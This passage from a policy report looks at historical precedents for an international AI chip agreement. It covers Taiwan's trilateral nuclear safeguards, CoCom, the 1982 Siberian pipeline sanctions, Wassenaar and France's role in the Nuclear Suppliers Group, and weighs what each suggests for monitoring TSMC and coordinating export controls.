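The closest precedent for an AI agreement is Taiwan's nuclear safeguards agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The IAEA's board approved it in February 1971. The three parties signed it on 6 December, six weeks after Taiwan lost its UN seat and three days before the board recognised Beijing as China's government. The agreement took effect on signature, without waiting for ratification.

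The table summarises the duties in *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972).

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | Use nothing on its inventory for a military purpose; report the nuclear material it produces; help inspectors do their work |
| United States | Make the same promise about listed plutonium and enriched uranium it receives from Taiwan; suspend its own inspection rights over items the IAEA is inspecting |
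| IAEA | Keep the inventories, inspect what is on them, and report any breach to both governments |

The inventory grew from whatever the United States supplied. A Taiwanese reactor was on it for as long as it held American fuel, and any plutonium produced from that fuel was immediately under safeguards. Washington and Taipei normally had to tell the IAEA about a delivery within two weeks after it arrived, and the IAEA then had 30 days to list the item or explain why it could not inspect it. Taiwan could send listed items to another country only if the IAEA, or an inspection system the IAEA accepted, would cover them there.

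If the IAEA could no longer inspect an item, it would remove the item from the inventory, and the United States would recover its own right to inspect it. The IAEA could give the United States its information about the item. Disputes would go to arbitrators whose decisions bound all three parties.

The agreement covered only part of Taiwan's nuclear programme. Taiwan had bought a research reactor from Canada, and the IAEA's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Government*, which the board approved in 1969, placed it under separate safeguards.

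In the months after Taiwan's expulsion, it was unclear whether IAEA inspections would continue. Aninoiu (1972), in a secret cable titled *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, reported that the IAEA was planning an inspection for May or June of that year, and that American, Canadian and Japanese officials wanted it to go ahead. The IAEA was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while keeping Beijing fully informed. This is one diplomat's account of a plan, but it is consistent with the following decades, when inspections continued and the IAEA avoided commenting on Taiwan's status.

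When the US ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, the Taiwan Relations Act kept the safeguards agreement and the underlying US nuclear cooperation agreement in force. In 1998 Taiwan accepted wider access for inspectors under the Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters with the IAEA, according to *IAEA*, a page by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. China had joined the IAEA 14 years earlier, but its membership did not prevent the agency from adding to Taiwan's duties.

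AIT and TECRO replaced the cooperation agreement with a new one, which took effect on 22 June 2014, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Taiwan-U.S* page. The text that the White House sent to Congress avoids the question of statehood by referring to "the authorities represented by TECRO" instead of a government. Congress reviewed the agreement under the Atomic Energy Act, a procedure that does not require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) also avoids the question. It counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds, in a footnote, "And Taiwan, China."

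### What American supply and pressure added

American companies built all of Taiwan's power reactors, and Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel and military protection. This gave Washington more influence than the safeguards agreement alone would have. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) contains declassified records of how Washington used that influence.

In September 1976 Taiwan promised to stop all work related to reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used fuel. By January the United States had learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was still in contact with a Dutch supplier of reprocessing technology. Then someone, probably an IAEA inspector, found an exit from the research reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Washington demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, give up its plutonium and place all its nuclear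 facilities, present and future, under the terms of the US agreement. Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, accepted these demands within weeks. A year later he complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

Suspect nuclear work in Taiwan continued despite American pressure. In 1978, American inspectors found signs of a possible secret enrichment programme. In 1988, US officials discovered a new laboratory for handling radioactive material at the institute, soon after its deputy director disappeared while on holiday. Burr reports that the CIA had recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear research establishment. The United States had the laboratory dismantled and the research reactor shut down before Taiwan had separated any plutonium.

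The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that Taiwan can accept intrusive inspections without joining a treaty as a state. It is weaker evidence that an inspection agreement would be enough, since Taiwan's compliance also depended heavily on American pressure and intelligence. Taiwan was also under authoritarian rule for most of this period, so its leaders could make concessions in secret that its present government would have to defend in public.

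### Applying the nuclear model to TSMC

No government has proposed a safeguards agreement for chips, so what follows is a projection. AIT, TECRO and the AI agreement's technical body would sign the safeguards agreement. American chipmaking tools would take the place of reactor fuel, and Taiwan's inventory would include any TSMC plant that contained one. That would cover all of TSMC's advanced plants from the start, whereas Taiwan's nuclear programme came under safeguards piece by piece.

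Each working die would count from the moment TSMC made it. If TSMC's customer wanted to send 10,000 finished processors to a data centre in Malaysia, Taiwan would have to notify the technical body in advance, and the processors could leave only after the body confirmed that it could monitor the data centre. The body would then move the 10,000 serial numbers from Taiwan's inventory to Malaysia's.

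Dutch and Japanese machines could go on the inventory too, so a chip agreement would not depend on American tools alone. When West German companies wanted to supply Taiwanese reactor projects in 1980, the IAEA told Bonn that their exports could go on the inventory of the trilateral agreement. American officials then drafted conditions for this, including approval by both Washington and Taipei, as Burr describes. A chip agreement could cover ASML's machines in the same way.

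Taiwan imported reactors and uranium, but it exports most of its AI processors, many of them to American companies. Under the nuclear agreement, most items that Taiwan returned to the United States left the inventory on arrival. A chip agreement could not copy this rule, because chips would leave the records when they reached American companies, the largest group of buyers and the one China cares about most. It could instead copy the rule for plutonium from Taiwan, which went onto an American inventory with an American promise about its use.

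The United States also depends on Taiwan more than it used to. Washington could once threaten to withhold reactor fuel from Taiwan with little harm to itself, but if it now withheld tools or spare parts from TSMC, Nvidia would soon run short of processors. Taiwan still relies on American arms and political support, which Washington could use as pressure, but doing so to enforce an agreement with China would be very controversial in both Taiwan and the United States.

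### Taiwan's own export law

Taiwan regulates sensitive exports under Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act. According to Allen and Goldston, the system includes lists of controlled goods, a list of restricted buyers and a catch-all rule for goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. As of March 2025, Taiwan treated China as a restricted destination only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment.

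Taiwan tightened its export controls in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies now need government permission to supply either. The United States had restricted both companies years earlier, so the main effect was to give Taiwanese prosecutors a domestic legal basis to act.

Several other laws protect the industry. Taiwan has screened chip companies' investments in China since 2002. Since 2022 it has given special legal protection to technology for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, and it reviews travel to China by people who work on such technologies. These laws could help keep TSMC's methods from a non-party, though they do not reveal how many chips TSMC makes.

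The most important gap is in services, which Taiwan does not control at all. A Taiwanese research institute, DSET, found in 2024 that the Chinese company Bitmain had designed and built controlled AI chips with the help of Taiwanese engineers it employed remotely in Taiwan, and with TSMC and ASE as suppliers. Goods passing through Taiwan's ports are another weak point. In 2007 the authorities discovered that a Taiwanese trading company had made 14 suspect transactions in two years, according to the Nautilus Institute's *A Black Hole in the Global Nonproliferation Regime*.

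The table compares what FDPRs, Taiwan's present law and a safeguards-style agreement could contribute to the six duties.

| Duty | FDPRs | Taiwan's present law | Safeguards-style agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips and tools to non-parties | Strong | Partial, mainly for listed goods and buyers | Strong, if chips can go only to monitored sites |
| Report production | Partial, through licences | No general report of AI chip output | Yes |
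| Track chips | Partial, and weaker after resale | Mostly limited to the first export | Yes, between monitored sites |
| Admit inspectors | Only with consent | Taiwanese officials only | Yes |
| Limit domestic AI training | Indirectly, by withholding new chips | No | Only if the text extends to data centres in Taiwan |
| Cap output if required | Exports only | No | Only if Taiwan agrees to a cap |

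A safeguards-style agreement would add little to the FDPRs in keeping chips from restricted buyers, since TSMC already obeys them and Taipei supported the October 2022 rules. It would be useful for reporting, tracking and inspection, which were missing when TSMC's dies reached Huawei.

Training limits and an output cap would go beyond the nuclear precedent. The IAEA checked that Taiwan did not divert material to weapons, but it did not limit how much electricity Taiwan's reactors could generate. Taiwan would also need a law to stop a company from training a model. The AI law its legislature passed in December 2025 sets out general principles and has no ceiling on training.

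### Would Beijing accept it?

China might reject any new agreement that Taiwan signed in its own right. It has kept Taiwan out of the World Health Organization's annual assembly since 2017, although disease control, like fishing, is a practical matter. China might also argue that its own ratification covered Taiwan and that inspectors should arrange their visits to TSMC through Beijing, which Taipei would certainly refuse.

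The nuclear case gives some reason for optimism. China rejected Taiwan's ratification of the NPT but has tolerated inspections there because it does not want Taiwan to have a bomb. It would have a similar interest in monitoring TSMC, which supplies most of the processors used by China's American competitors. Without monitors in Taiwan, China could not check whether the United States was keeping to a cap on chips. China might therefore accept monitoring there under careful wording, such as "the authorities represented by TECRO" or a footnote.

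The IAEA's arrangement with Taiwan dates from when Taiwan held China's seat, so it didn't need Beijing's approval. An AI agreement would need a new arrangement, negotiated with China taking part. The World Trade Organization and the Pacific tuna body are better precedents in this respect because China accepted Taiwan's participation in both, but neither sends inspectors into Taiwan's most valuable factories.

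### Would Taipei accept it?

Many people in Taiwan think the chip industry helps protect the island, because a war that stopped production would hurt the whole world. Former president Tsai Ing-wen called the industry a "silicon shield". A cap on AI chips could weaken that protection. It would also be expensive, because high-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, brought in more than half of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

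The inspectors' nationality would be a harder issue. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to support independent verification by both the United States and China. In Taiwan, this could put Chinese officials inside plants that China's armed forces might one day try to seize or destroy, which Taipei would surely refuse. The agreement could let Taiwan turn down proposed inspectors, as the IAEA lets governments do. Neutral inspectors could then report their totals to China without sharing plant layouts or customers' designs, but China would have to trust figures it could not check.

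Taipei would also want something in return, most naturally greater recognition. It has already tried to use chips for this purpose. In September 2025, after South Africa downgraded Taiwan's office there, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to the country, then suspended them two days later. A seat with a vote, under a name Taiwan liked, would make an AI agreement easier to defend in Taipei but harder for Beijing to accept. Security guarantees or assured access to AI chips might be easier to negotiate.

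Even an agreement between unofficial offices would take time. Taiwanese law requires the government to submit important international agreements to the legislature, where opposition parties have held a majority since 2024. AIT and TECRO signed a modest trade agreement in June 2023, and it took effect 18 months later. An agreement to inspect TSMC would be far more contentious, so the FDPRs would probably have to cover TSMC's exports for at least that long.

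## CoCom, an export-control regime without a treaty

From January 1950 to March 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris and agreed on what its members would not sell to the Soviet Union, China and other communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and no parliament ratified it. It is therefore a useful precedent for chipmaking countries that want to act together before or instead of joining an AI agreement. Belfield lists it among the regimes comparable to his Secure Chips Agreement, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for the restrictions on transfers that they propose.

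### Three lists and a weekly meeting

CoCom's founders probably never wrote down what they had agreed, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979). They undertook to follow licensing rules that all of them had accepted. The first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey by 1953. Spain and Australia brought the total to 17 in the 1980s, but South Korea and Taiwan never joined.

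CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with possible military uses. Members rarely argued about weapons or nuclear items, so most of the committee's work concerned the industrial list. That list had three parts: goods that members would not sell without the committee's permission, goods they would sell only up to a set quantity, and goods they could sell if they monitored the buyer's use and reported the sale.

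If a Dutch company wanted to sell a listed computer to a Polish factory in 1977, the Dutch government would ask CoCom for an exception. Every other member would review the request, and any one of them could block the sale by objecting. The committee met weekly and was supposed to decide within 18 days, though it could extend the deadline.

In practice the committee approved most requests. In 1977 it considered 1,087 and rejected 31, 30 of which the United States had opposed. American companies accounted for 419 of the requests, partly because they led the world in computers. US agencies often missed the 18-day deadline, and some European officials suspected them of stalling to help American firms. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the suspicion might be unfounded, but acknowledged that American behaviour encouraged it.

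CoCom could not punish a member that ignored a decision. A government could declare that its national interest required a sale, although a State Department official estimated that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years. Governments settled some difficult cases privately without bringing them to the committee. Only national law could punish a company, and CoCom depended on exporters to report their sales honestly. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), an early-1980s note that the agency later released, called this perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom's effectiveness.

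Secrecy made CoCom easier to maintain. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that it would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly. Ratification would also have forced governments to defend the embargo in parliament. CoCom is good evidence that informality can keep reluctant governments involved. But an AI agreement would have to operate more openly, since companies would need to know its training limits and rival governments would want to check each other's compliance.

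### American aid and the fear of Soviet power

The United States had great influence over its allies when CoCom began. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act, countries that shipped restricted goods to the communist bloc could lose American aid.

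Washington never carried out the threat. The act let the president continue aid if stopping it would harm American security, and approved CoCom exceptions gave him grounds to do so, so the lack of penalties doesn't show that every ally complied. The State Department also published an annual report on countries' sales of US-embargoed goods, which may have deterred some governments. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion, less than Western Europe's $2.5 billion in trade with the East.

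The United States had more lasting influence through its control of American technology. A French company that wanted to resell a controlled American component to the Soviet Union needed a US licence as well as CoCom's approval. Access to the American market also gave the United States influence, because most exporters had far more to lose there than in Eastern Europe.

But the members also had their own reasons to limit Soviet military power. NATO decided in the early 1950s to rely on better technology to offset its opponents' strength, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Selling that technology to the Soviet Union would have given up that advantage. Japan had territorial disputes with the Soviet Union, and its officials could cite the CoCom list when they wanted to refuse a Soviet or Chinese request.

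Scholars disagree about which influence mattered more. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who compiled the aid figures above, emphasised American pressure in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968). The American political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued in *Economic Containment* (1992) that threats to withhold aid mattered less than Adler-Karlsson thought, and gave more weight to the Korean War and the allies' own view of the Soviet threat.

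The length of the embargo list is consistent with both accounts. It grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later, when the allies were fighting in Korea and still depended heavily on American aid. It fell from 265 to 170 between March and August 1954, after the war ended. The later record supports Mastanduno's account, because CoCom survived for decades after large-scale aid stopped. The National Academies reported that the United States even persuaded the other members to stop allowing exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Shared fear seems to have sustained a core of controls, while American pressure probably helped make the early list broader than the allies wanted.

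### Britain rejects the stricter China list

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate committee to restrict trade with China and North Korea. For a time, its controls on China covered about 200 more goods than CoCom's controls on the Soviet Union, a difference known as the "China differential".

The stricter controls on China became harder to justify after the Korean armistice of 1953. China could obtain some of the restricted goods through the Soviet Union, and Britain wanted to trade more with China, partly for the sake of Hong Kong. In 1957 the United States offered to relax the controls on China but insisted on keeping them stricter than those on the Soviet Union. On 30 May the British government announced that it would apply the same controls to both countries. Japan and most other members soon followed.

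The United States protested but did not end aid or withdraw from CoCom, and it kept its own trade embargo on China until 1971. Unanimity had not protected the stricter rules, because CoCom could not make Britain obey them. But Britain still controlled goods on the ordinary list, so the regime survived the loss of the stricter rules.

Scher and Thiergart identify a similar weakness in shared controls on AI chips. They describe an international authority that would license exports to listed countries, but think the arrangement would be difficult to secure against a member that later decided to break away. Britain's decision in 1957 was a mild version of that problem. It would be more serious if the country leaving an AI arrangement were the only supplier of a particular machine.

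### The Siberian pipeline

The United States had tried to obstruct a Soviet pipeline before the 1982 dispute. In November 1962 it persuaded NATO to restrict sales of large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It used NATO because it expected Britain to refuse to agree in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan continued to sell similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

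Twenty years later, the dispute was about natural gas. Western European companies had agreed to supply equipment for a pipeline from Urengoy in northern Siberia to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared the project would make its allies dependent on Soviet gas and earn Moscow foreign currency. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban covered General Electric's rotors, a key component of the turbines that would pump the gas.

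At first the administration left open whether it would also block contracts that European companies had already signed. The State Department used that threat to seek tighter credit for the Soviet Union, and by May 1982 it had won Western governments' agreement to charge Moscow higher interest rates. Nephew (2019), in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*, reports that American diplomats then negotiated a wider bargain in which France would support limits on credit if the United States left the pipeline alone and helped to support the franc. Reagan refused to honour the arrangement, and on 18 June he extended the ban to foreign companies.

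#### How the United States claimed jurisdiction

The new rules covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even when the subsidiaries made equipment without American parts or technology. They also covered foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The Congressional Research Service (1982) traced the US claim of authority over these licensees to contract clauses that the United States had required since the early 1950s. The clauses committed the foreign company to follow US rules when it resold American technology or products made with it.

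The June rules went further by applying to technology that companies had received years earlier, if they still paid royalties for it. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983) explains that earlier controls had generally required written promises from the foreign recipient. The June rules also covered goods from plants based on American technical data, much as today's foreign direct product rules do. The main legal difference for a chip exporter is that the modern rules can apply without a licensing contract.

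The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) objected that goods and technology have no nationality. European governments also told their companies to ignore the regulations.

#### Orders to defy the embargo

Companies had started to comply with the American rules before their governments intervened. France then announced on 22 July that French firms must honour their contracts. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade to forbid four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, from complying. Italy and West Germany also backed their exporters.

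The first direct confrontation involved Dresser-France, a French subsidiary of a Texas company. Its American parent told it not to deliver compressors it had made for the pipeline. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services, and three days later workers loaded the compressors onto a ship under police supervision. That afternoon the US Commerce Department issued an order cutting Dresser-France off from American exports.

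Washington imposed similar penalties on other companies, including Creusot-Loire of France, Nuovo Pignone of Italy and John Brown. It soon limited the penalties to oil and gas equipment because full bans might have ruined John Brown, which was already in financial trouble. According to Perlow, the commerce secretary estimated that the orders would cost each of the four companies between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. American companies would lose about $600 million.

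A Dutch court considered the same rules in a contract dispute. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company ultimately owned by an American one, had agreed to sell a French firm 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground. Quimbee, a legal education company, notes that the delivery terms named the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver because of the American embargo. The District Court in The Hague ordered it to do so on 17 September 1982, in a judgment reprinted as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992).

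The court held that Sensor was a Dutch company despite its American owner, and that the United States could not justify its rule by the sale's effect on American territory or security. The embargo therefore did not excuse Sensor from its contract. This was an urgent ruling by a lower court, and it depended on who owned the company. It doesn't settle how a Dutch court would rule if ASML, which is not an American subsidiary, refused to ship a machine containing American parts.

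#### Why the United States withdrew

The sanctions divided Washington as well as the alliance. Members of Congress considered requiring allied approval for such measures, which is almost the reverse of the MATCH Act's approach. European governments resented that Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union while asking their manufacturers to give up contracts.

Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November. He announced a "substantial agreement" with the allies on trade and credit, but the French foreign ministry said within hours that France was not a party to it. European firms signed $1.5 billion of new contracts with the Soviet Union over the next six months, according to Nephew.

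The pipeline dispute is strong evidence that a company's willingness to obey US rules can depend on its own government. Dresser-France appeared ready to obey until the French government intervened. TSMC gave up Huawei's business in 2020, but Taiwan's government had not ordered it to do otherwise. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to complete a sale, ASML would face a conflict similar to Dresser-France's, and its earlier obedience would be a poor guide to its response.

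The United States would have more leverage over a chip supplier than it had over the turbine makers. Some General Electric rotors were already in Europe when the embargo began, and Alsthom-Atlantique of France had a licence to make more. The Soviet Union was also developing its own rotors. ASML and TSMC need a continuing supply of American parts, tools and software, so a government order could protect them from local penalties but could not replace the supplies they lost. But the United States also needs their products, which would give it a reason to limit any penalties, as it had commercial reasons to do with European firms in 1982.

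### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales

CoCom survived the pipeline dispute, but another breach was already under way. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, sold a Soviet shipyard large milling machines that could cut ship propellers to precise shapes. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied computer controls for them. CoCom's rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine described the equipment to Japanese officials as a simpler model that it could export.

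An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about it in 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. American officials kept pursuing the case, and it became public in 1987. The officials argued that the machines had helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines, though critics pointed out that Soviet submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

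The threat to Toshiba's American sales quickly had effects. The parent company's chairman and president resigned, and Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for serious export violations from three years to five. Norway also tightened its controls. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period, with some exceptions.

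Toshiba is a better example of American pressure strengthening an ally's law than the pipeline is, because the Japanese government agreed that the sale was illegal and was not being asked to abandon its own trade policy. The case also shows that a shared control list could do little about an exporter that described its goods falsely. CoCom had no inspectors to send to the factory or the shipyard, and it learned of the sale from a private informant, much as TSMC and US officials learned from an outside laboratory about the dies in Huawei's processors.

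### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members lost their common enemy when communist governments fell in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up. They cut the industrial list and became more interested in trade with the region. They also wanted Russia to help control arms sales to other countries, which it could hardly do while it was a target of the embargo. In November 1993 they agreed to end CoCom, and it closed on 31 March 1994. Many members kept similar controls under national law until the Wassenaar Arrangement began in July 1996.

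Wassenaar kept the idea of shared lists, but gave governments much more freedom over individual sales.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The United States and its allies | A wider group that includes Russia but not China |
| Purpose | Keep strategic goods from communist countries | Prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and sensitive technology |
| Decision on a listed sale | Unanimous approval for embargoed goods | The exporting government decides |
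| Sale that another member opposes | One objection can block it | The exporter may proceed, but must sometimes report it |

Suppose Japan refuses to license a machine on Wassenaar's list of sensitive goods, and another member approves essentially the same sale within three years. That member is supposed to notify the other participants within 60 days, but it doesn't need Japan's permission. Under CoCom, Japan could have objected before the machine was shipped.

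*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes Wassenaar as a model for controlling AI chips. It proposes an international body that would set technical thresholds, classify buyers and decide how many chips they could receive, while national governments enforced the rules. Wassenaar is a good precedent for the shared thresholds and national enforcement, but the limits on quantities would be closer to the middle part of CoCom's industrial list. If governments could depart from those limits whenever they chose, a buyer refused by one country might order from another.

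### A CoCom for AI chips

The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could form a chip committee on CoCom's model, though no such committee exists now. It could agree on which chips, memory and manufacturing equipment to control, and each government would license exports under its own law. Taiwan could join an informal committee more easily than a treaty, though China would probably object to Taiwan's participation.

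The committee could review exceptions much as CoCom did. If ASML wanted to sell a listed machine to a plant outside the participating countries, the Dutch government would submit the order and the other members would have a fixed period to object. The members could treat silence after the deadline as approval, to prevent any one government from using delays to protect its own companies. This rule would be risky for the most dangerous equipment.

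A committee like CoCom would work best if its members shared a reason to refuse sales. For much of CoCom's history, that reason was fear of Soviet military power. A government worried about advanced AI might have a similar reason to restrict chip exports, but one that thought the danger was exaggerated would mainly see lost sales. The United States could press reluctant allies, but the disputes of 1957 and 1982 suggest that pressure would be unreliable once several of them rejected the policy together.

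A larger difference is that CoCom treated China as a target, whereas the MIRI draft would make it one of the agreement's two leading powers. If China joined a committee with CoCom's unanimity rule, it could block an exception for a plant in a country that Washington wanted to supply. If China stayed outside, the committee could restrict its access to chips but would give it no assurance in return.

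CoCom also left its members free to produce and use controlled technology. The United States limited computer sales to the Soviet Union without accepting a limit on American computers, and Britain and France tested their first nuclear weapons while they were members. A similar committee could meet most of an AI agreement's requirement to deny goods to outsiders and could share some information about how those goods are used. It would not send inspectors to SK Hynix's plants, cap TSMC's output or stop a company in Tokyo from starting a prohibited training run.

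## France as a nuclear supplier outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

CoCom's members restricted sales to countries they all regarded as adversaries. Nuclear exporters faced a harder problem in the 1970s, because many of their buyers were friendly governments. France, one of the most important exporters, had refused to sign the NPT, but it still helped write common export rules in 1975, nearly 17 years before it joined the treaty. Its record is a useful precedent for a producing country that might follow an AI agreement's export rules without ratifying the agreement.

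### Why France refused to sign

France tested its first nuclear weapon in February 1960. President Charles de Gaulle wanted an arsenal that did not depend on the United States, and he thought only nuclear powers should negotiate about nuclear weapons. France left its seat empty at the Geneva conference that drafted the NPT because countries without nuclear weapons were taking part, according to the Wilson Center's *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, a history based on French archives. French diplomats complained that the treaty would "consolidate nuclear monopolies" and legalise discrimination between states. France objected on principle, since the NPT allowed any country that had tested a weapon before 1967 to keep its arsenal.

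France also had reasons to want the treaty to succeed. It would help keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and France needed American nuclear material for its civilian programme. In 1968 French officials considered vetoing the accompanying UN Security Council resolution, which might have wrecked the treaty, but France did not use its veto.

In 1967 Francis Perrin, the high commissioner of France's Atomic Energy Commission, advised against signing the treaty, but thought France should publicly promise not to give nuclear weapons to other countries or help them build any. On 12 June 1968 the French delegate, Armand Bérard, told the UN General Assembly that France would not sign because the real issue was nuclear disarmament. But he said France would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it", according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The treaty on the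 non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968). France then abstained when the assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4.

Bérard's promise was a political statement, so no other government could enforce it. The NPT requires IAEA safeguards on its parties' exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons, but Bérard did not say which French civilian exports would need safeguards or what the buyer would have to accept.

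### French terms for joining the London talks

After the NPT took effect, a committee of exporters led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger listed the equipment that would require safeguards. France was not a member because the committee's work was tied to the treaty, which France had not signed. American officials worried that other exporters would ignore the list if France could sell the same goods without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of US government records.

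Closing the gap became urgent on 18 May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a small, confidential meeting of the main nuclear exporters. West Germany would attend only if France did, which gave France considerable bargaining power.

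French diplomats feared that other countries would accuse France of joining a cartel, or that the other exporters would isolate it and press it to adopt policies it disliked. So they asked for assurances that the group would decide by consensus, not affect contracts already signed, and keep its meetings confidential. Kissinger agreed in April 1975. Talks began in London later that month among the United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. These seven countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

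By November they had agreed on guidelines. Before a sale, an exporter would get the buyer's promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive and to protect them from theft. Exporters would supply anything on a shared "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards, and would use restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. The guidelines were "common policies" that each government applied through its own law, so they were a political commitment and not a treaty. The IAEA published them in February 1978.

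### What France would not accept

The hardest issue was how much of a buyer's nuclear programme the IAEA should inspect. Suppose France sold a reactor to a country that had already built another one by itself. France favoured "project safeguards", under which the IAEA would inspect only the French reactor and the material it used or produced. Canada wanted "full-scope safeguards", under which the buyer would have to open both reactors to inspection before it could receive the French one.

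France argued that requiring full-scope safeguards would amount to imposing the NPT's obligations on other countries. This was consistent with its refusal to sign the treaty, which requires such safeguards of members without nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States preferred the Canadian approach, but Kissinger would not risk losing France over it. French officials also told the British they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, as Stewart (2025) reports in *Finally a functional regime*, a history of the group based on British archives.

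In 1976 a French company contracted to build two power reactors at Koeberg in South Africa, which had not joined the NPT and was developing an enrichment plant that the IAEA could not inspect. Both reactors were running by 1985. They were under safeguards, but South Africa was meanwhile making nuclear weapons with uranium from its own plant. Had France required full-scope safeguards, South Africa would have had to open that plant to inspectors or forgo the French reactors.

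### Three reprocessing plants

France also agreed to supply reprocessing plants to Japan, South Korea and Pakistan. The three sales had different outcomes.

| Buyer | Agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | French design for a plant at Tokai | Completed; the plant began operating in 1977 |
| South Korea | Contract signed in April 1975 | The French president withheld approval, and South Korea cancelled in January 1976 before construction |
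| Pakistan | Contract signed in 1974 | France delayed and then cancelled, after its engineers had delivered much of the design |

#### South Korea

President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. His government approached the French Atomic Energy Commission in May 1972 and signed a contract for a plant with the French engineering company SGN on 12 April 1975. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki (Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*).

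The NPT did not prohibit the sale. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, partly because Canada had made this a condition of selling it a reactor. In September the IAEA approved safeguards for the French plant. The United States therefore had to rely on its influence over the buyer and the supplier.

The United States interpreted its nuclear cooperation agreement with South Korea as giving it a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors, and South Korea accepted this interpretation. The veto resembles modern US controls that follow American goods abroad, except that South Korea had consented to the agreement behind it. But the veto did not cover the French plant, so the United States could not stop SGN by refusing a licence.

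The US ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant and warned that it could lose an American loan for its second Kori reactor. South Korean ministers refused in September 1975 and again later that autumn. They thought the demand was discriminatory because Japan was buying a much larger French plant. Sneider replied that Japan was not next to North Korea.

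France was easier to persuade. Its representative on the IAEA's board said that there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales" and that France would accept cancellation if SGN recovered its costs. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* puts those costs at $4 million. But the French government did not want to be the one to end the deal. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing faced opposition from his prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and from officials at the Atomic Energy Commission who supported de Gaulle's independent nuclear policy. He was also seeking American missile technology and a powerful computer. Choi and Lee (2024) conclude in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* that he therefore delayed approval and asked President Ford to make South Korea withdraw.

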